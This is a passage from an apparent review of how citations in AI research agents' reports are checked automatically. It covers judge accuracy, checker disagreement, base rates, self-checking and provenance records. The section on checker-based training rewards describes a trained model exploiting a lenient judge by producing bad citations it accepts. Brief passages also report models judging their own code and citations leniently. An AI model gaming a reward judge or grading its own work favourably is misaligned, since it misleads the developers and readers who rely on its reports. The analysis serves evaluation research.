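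They tested this with 18 classifiers on citations from information science that three experts had labeled. Compared with the older approach of searching with the original sentence, macro F1 rose by an average of 12% for small classification models and 10% for generative ones. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results. Better evidence explained most of the gain. Some of that gain may come from the search method, since the new system uses a language model to choose the evidence, while older ones used word matching and a ranking model.

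*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) matches uncited sentences to citations by having a model identify which earlier sentences each one relies on. The uncited sentence then inherits their citations. This lets the checker test claims that a simpler one would skip, but the model can pick the wrong earlier sentences.

A failed download is weak evidence against a citation. Onweller and colleagues count paywalled and blocked pages as failed links, and they warn that pages can change between the research and the check. Jeong's first count of invented references was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary server limits as missing records. The corrected count was about 35 of 4,863 identifiers. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, instructs the judge not to treat a failed download as a contradiction.

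Reading only the beginning of a page saves money, but Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that it raised the apparent share of unsupported citations severalfold. They instead move a window over the whole text, so that support anywhere on the page counts. Onweller and colleagues' relevance judge receives only 5,000 characters of a page, which may be enough to recognize the topic but not to find a particular figure.

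The result of an entailment test depends on how much the reader may infer. In one case from Seo and colleagues, a document called a football team "United" and the claim called it the "Red Devils". A reader would accept the claim only if they knew that both names refer to Manchester United. The *CompareDR* prompt allows several sources to support a claim together but forbids the judge to fill in missing premises. *Verify with Caution* (2025), an analysis of automatic factuality measures, covers only checks against a single document, so it leaves out claims that need two.

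More context can also make checking cheaper. When Han and colleagues checked claims that cited the same source in groups of 20 instead of one at a time, F1 rose from 87.3 to 91.6 and the cost fell by 72%. They think grouping the claims helped the model interpret the document's structure.

### Accuracy against human labels

An early test, *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), had GPT-4 check the citations of Microsoft's New Bing search engine. GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time, but New Bing also ran on GPT-4, which the paper warns could have skewed the result.

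*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro F1 of about 80%. On questions written by experts, no model exceeded 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. In a review of more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made when reasoning step by step, over 66% came from missed details or from failing to make an inference that people make naturally. Another 27% arose because the human labelers had seen the whole web page while the model saw only an extract, so some of these verdicts may have been reasonable given the text the model received.

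A checker can also be so strict that it rejects most correct citations along with the wrong ones. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge citations in computer science papers. It accepted no wrong ones, but it accepted only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when it read abstracts and 36% to 38% when it read full papers. Their own agent instead searches for the paper that a passage should cite. It found the paper originally cited in 68.1% of cases, compared with 69.2% for people. Human experts approved some of the alternatives it suggested, so a citation that differs from the agent's choice is not necessarily wrong.

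Other checkers test only whether a reference exists and whether its title, authors and other details are right. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a set of real and false references to test them. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of the false references that the researchers had generated (1,809 of 2,500) and 72% of those from real manuscripts (338 of 467). This task should be easier than judging whether a source supports a claim.

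Results from the second half of 2026 vary widely. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims from peer reviews. About 20 of the 29 disagreements were one step apart on a scale of supported, partially supported and not supported. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking the references in scientific manuscripts, agreed with people on 71% of verdicts. For the local test that Hirsch and colleagues used to trace lost sources, the figure was 76%. The tests differ too much to rank the checkers by these figures, but the figures give some idea of how far a single verdict can be trusted.

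A single accuracy score can also hide opposite kinds of error. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* tested judges on 624 claim-citation pairs from a document with many planted errors, where only 115 of the citations supported their claims. Two of the judges had similar F1 scores. The error counts in the table follow from the published scores and rejection rates.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
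|---|---|---|
| F1 for supported claims | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Good citations rejected | 21 of 115 (18%) | 54 of 115 (47%) |
| Bad citations accepted | about 71 of 509 (14%) | about 12 of 509 (2%) |

The judge gpt-oss-120b erred mainly by rejecting good citations, which the study concludes is judges' main fault. But GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted more than three times as many citations as it wrongly rejected, because the document contained so many bad ones. Which judge is better depends on whether accepting a bad citation or rejecting a good one does more harm.

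### When people or judges disagree about the right answer

Accuracy figures depend on the human labels being right. Seo and colleagues rechecked suspicious labels in their collection of 1,749 cases and found that 117 (6.7%) were wrong and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. Most of the ambiguity came from incomplete documents or words with several meanings. About a tenth of it was numerical, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

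Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the nine checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact checking, fell from second to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck had scored slightly higher than o1 before these changes (73.4 to 72.7), but afterward o1 led by 85.4 to 81.2.

This correction may favor large general models. People reviewed a case only if at least one of four such models had disagreed with the original label and three model judges had approved the disagreeing model's reasoning. Disagreement from a small specialized model did not trigger a review, even if it was justified. The researchers excluded the four models from the ranking, but o1 and the other large models that remained may reason like them. Even so, the result is a good reason to ignore differences of a few points between checkers.

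Agreeing on the criteria in advance can make judges more consistent. Jeong's benchmark consists of biomedical questions that nobody has yet answered, so there is no answer key. Instead, a model writes a checklist of five to eight items for each question, and every judge uses the same list. One question is whether treatments aimed at the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, can slow Alzheimer's disease. An answer must acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial and must not claim that one is proven.

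Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and the judge gives it 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't:

Score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of weights

An answer that meets a checklist item of weight 3, partly meets one of weight 2 and misses one of weight 1 scores (3 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The rank correlation between judges was 0.82 with these checklists, up from 0.35 with free grading on broad qualities.

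Both figures measure how much language models agree on the quality of whole answers, not whether their judgments are right, and judges that share a checklist can also share its mistakes. Jeong gave sample answers to the model that wrote the checklists, but only as background, because a judge had found that about 74% of the citations in those answers did not support their claims. Some of the answers' errors could still have reached the checklists.

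Jeong's citation results show the gap between agreement and accuracy more directly. One agent stated that a vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a real article about eye medicine that never mentions a vaccine. Two models judged how often citations to existing sources failed in this way. GLM-5.1 put the rate at 15.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 10.6%. The two models agreed fairly well on individual citations (kappa 0.76), but non-experts who did a preliminary check agreed with them much less (kappa 0.29 and 0.51).

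### The same citations under different checkers

Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same answers from research agents. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest. The checkers' accuracy on 208 human-labeled pairs of scientific claims and passages explains much of the difference.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
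|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The strict checkers reported more unsupported citations partly because they rejected many good ones. Checkers also disagreed on which citations to flag. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. A figure such as "12% unsupported" therefore means little without the name of the checker and the rules it followed.

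Three of these checkers give a score as well as a verdict, and by their scores they separated good citations from bad ones about equally well (AUROC 0.87 to 0.90). They differed mainly in where they drew the line. A user can draw it in a more principled way by taking n citations that people have labeled unsupported, sorting them by the checker's support score from lowest to highest, and using the score in position k as the threshold:

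k = (n + 1) × desired catch rate, rounded up

With 99 labeled examples and a desired catch rate of 90%, k is 90. The system flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example. On average, this catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations, provided they resemble the labeled ones.

That condition matters a great deal. Goo and colleagues set the threshold with easy examples, in which the passage came from the right paper but had little to do with the claim. The threshold caught 90% of bad citations in similar examples, as promised, but only 37% in harder ones, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Most bad citations in deep research reports link to relevant pages, so the harder examples are a better guide to how the check would perform on those reports. Resetting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee, but the system then flags more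 good citations too.

### How many flags are right

The value of a flag also depends on what share of the citations are bad. Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. The table applies these rates to two sets of 1,000 claims.

| | 300 unsupported | 50 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Supported claims flagged | 70 | 95 |
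| All flags | 310 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 30% |
| Claims passed | 690 | 865 |
| Unsupported claims among those passed | 60 (8.7%) | 10 (1.2%) |

In general, if u is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of those that the checker catches and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags:

Share of flags that are right = uc ÷ (uc + (1 − u)f)

The checker is the same in both columns, but most of its flags in the second column are false alarms. As research systems make fewer unsupported claims, their checkers' flags will become less reliable unless the checkers improve too. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, such as AttributionBench. If half of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, 89% of the flags would be right.

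The number of flags can also be a misleading measure of a system. In the first column, the checker flags 31% of claims when 30% are unsupported, but only because its 60 misses and 70 false alarms nearly cancel out. In the second, it flags 13.5% when 5% are unsupported. If two systems both make few unsupported claims, a comparison of their flag counts may therefore mostly reflect false alarms.

Running the same checker again after fixing the flagged claims won't help much, since it will probably miss the same errors. If someone corrects all 240 bad claims in the first column, 60 remain. A second checker with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of the first checker's, would catch 48 of them and raise 94 false alarms. Only 34% of its flags would be right, so each further round takes more human work per error found.

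### Can the writing model check its own citations?

A model that misread a page while writing may misread it the same way while checking. GPT-5 judged its own failing code too leniently, but there is less evidence on citations. In Jeong's audit, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both judged citations from three models, one of which was GLM-5.1.

| Citations written by | Unsupported according to GLM-5.1 | Unsupported according to Claude Opus 4.7 |
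|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 13.1% | 7.6% |

Of the two judges, GLM-5.1 was stricter on the other two models' citations and more lenient on its own, as we would expect if it were biased toward its own work. But it wrote only 97 of the citations, so the gap in its favor is about eight citations. It still rejected more than half of its own citations, so a self-check can find many errors even if it is biased.

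A method can apparently find an answer's source without having written the answer. Goo and colleagues tested how often different methods could find the passage in a research paper that supports an answer. Two Gemma models picked the right passage 74% to 76% of the time, and two Qwen models did so 51% to 52% of the time. BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, was right 69% of the time. BM25 can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, so the system still has to run an entailment test on the result.

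Giving the checker a fresh context, without the draft or the reasoning behind it, may help because it removes the pressure to defend earlier work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrongly attributed numbers in papers written by AI agents, ran one of its checkers this way. Claude Opus 5.5 received each claim in a separate call from an empty folder, with only the labeling guide, the surrounding text and the three best-matching pieces of evidence. But a fresh context can't remove a misunderstanding built into the model, and Kaddour and colleagues' raters were overconfident even with a fresh context.

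A model from another company is a better choice, though it may make many of the same mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 93.6% of decisions about relevance and support. Their published scores imply that each was wrong on roughly one decision in six. Because they disagreed on only 6.4%, they must have shared most of their mistakes. Some of these may reflect the human reviewer's standards rather than real errors, but a second judge would not have exposed them either way.

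The model that wrote the report can reasonably run the first check, in a fresh context containing only the claim and the cited page. A second check is preferably run by a different model. A person should read the sources cited for the most important claims, including some that both models passed.

### When the checker supplies the training reward

Developers can train a model to cite better by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its citations, but this also reinforces the checker's mistakes. If a citation scores 1 when it passes and -1 when it fails, and a claim without a citation scores 0, then with the error rates measured above, the average reward for a good citation would be 0.63 under GPT-5.4-mini but only 0.06 under gpt-oss-120b, which rejects almost half of them. A model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the checker would gain almost nothing by citing a good source, and might learn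 to cite less or to write vaguer claims.

A lenient judge creates the opposite problem, because it can reward bad citations. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, a bad citation would lose 0.72 on average. But if the model being trained found a kind of bad citation that the judge accepts 60% of the time, each one would earn 0.20 on average, and training would make that kind more common. The judge's average error rate, measured before training, would then no longer apply.

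*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* describes both risks but includes no training experiment to test them. It cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weak judge produced gains that stronger judges did not confirm. It also cites evidence that a model can improve under a weaker supervisor if the supervisor's judgments point in the right direction, so an imperfect checker may still be useful as a reward.

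Once developers use a checker's scores as the reward for training a model, those scores are no longer an independent measure of that model's citations. To evaluate the trained model, developers need a different checker and human labels of the model's own output.

### What support cannot show

Even a perfect entailment test would show only that the page contains the claim. Goo and colleagues illustrated this by running their checker on 843 medical questions whose correct label was the study's yes-or-no conclusion. As they expected, the checker's verdicts had almost no relationship to the conclusions (kappa 0.02).

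The source may be wrong or fraudulent. Rasheed and colleagues report that studies fabricated with AI have appeared in Google Scholar. They also report that the publisher Wiley had retracted more than 11,300 papers by 2024 after investigating paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

Sources may also depend on one another. If three newspapers repeat a chip company's press release, a report that cites all four has four supporting citations but only one source of information. Mistakes can spread in the same way. Many later papers cited a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction (He et al.). A checker that compared those papers with the letter might have caught the misuse, but one that compared a new report with one of the later papers would have found full support.

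Finally, a source can be accurate and independent but unrepresentative. One study may have found an effect that ten others didn't. Search tools add to this risk because, as Rasheed and colleagues point out, they rank pages by similarity of topic. A study that found a treatment works may look as relevant as one that found it doesn't, and an agent can cite whichever fits its answer.

Some evaluations add separate checks for these problems. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a human reviewer confirms that each source exists, that it supports the exact claim, and that it is on a list of permitted sources. The list keeps out content farms, but someone has to write one for each subject, and even reputable sources can be wrong. *CompareDR* requires two verdicts on every claim, one based only on the report's citations and the other on all available evidence. A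 true claim with a bad citation fails the first and passes the second.

### Recording the passage behind each claim

Much of the work of checking a citation is recovering the passage the system relied on. Saving that passage with the claim would make several of the six steps unnecessary. Some tools already do part of this. For example, Anthropic's Citations API returns the exact position of the cited text within a document.

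Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard for judging such records by four measures: how many claims have recorded evidence (provenance coverage), whether that evidence supports them (provenance soundness), whether the record includes evidence against a claim (contradiction transparency), and how much work a person needs to do to check it (audit effort). Existing standards such as W3C PROV record which program produced which file. That helps someone repeat a process, but it doesn't explain why a claim should be believed.

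A record for the chip plant could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The plant will open in 2027 |
| Passage | "We hope to begin production in 2027" |
| Source | Company press release, with a saved copy and the date of access |
| Relation to the claim | Partial support, because the company states a hope |
| Evidence against the claim | A newspaper report of a delay to 2028 |
| Independence | The source is the company itself |
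| Checked by | Name and version of the model, or name of the person |

The saved copy preserves the source if the page later changes, and the exact passage spares the checker from searching a long document. The fields for opposing evidence and independence cover problems that an entailment test can't detect, but only if the agent looks for that information and records it honestly. A model can also fill in a passage to fit a claim it has already written, so the system should save passages as agents read them.

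Such records are still uncommon. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, only 38% of the 24 runnable research systems had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Claim-level records would also be useful after a report is finished. If a journal retracts a paper, the report's owner could look up all the claims that cite it and check whether other evidence still supports them.
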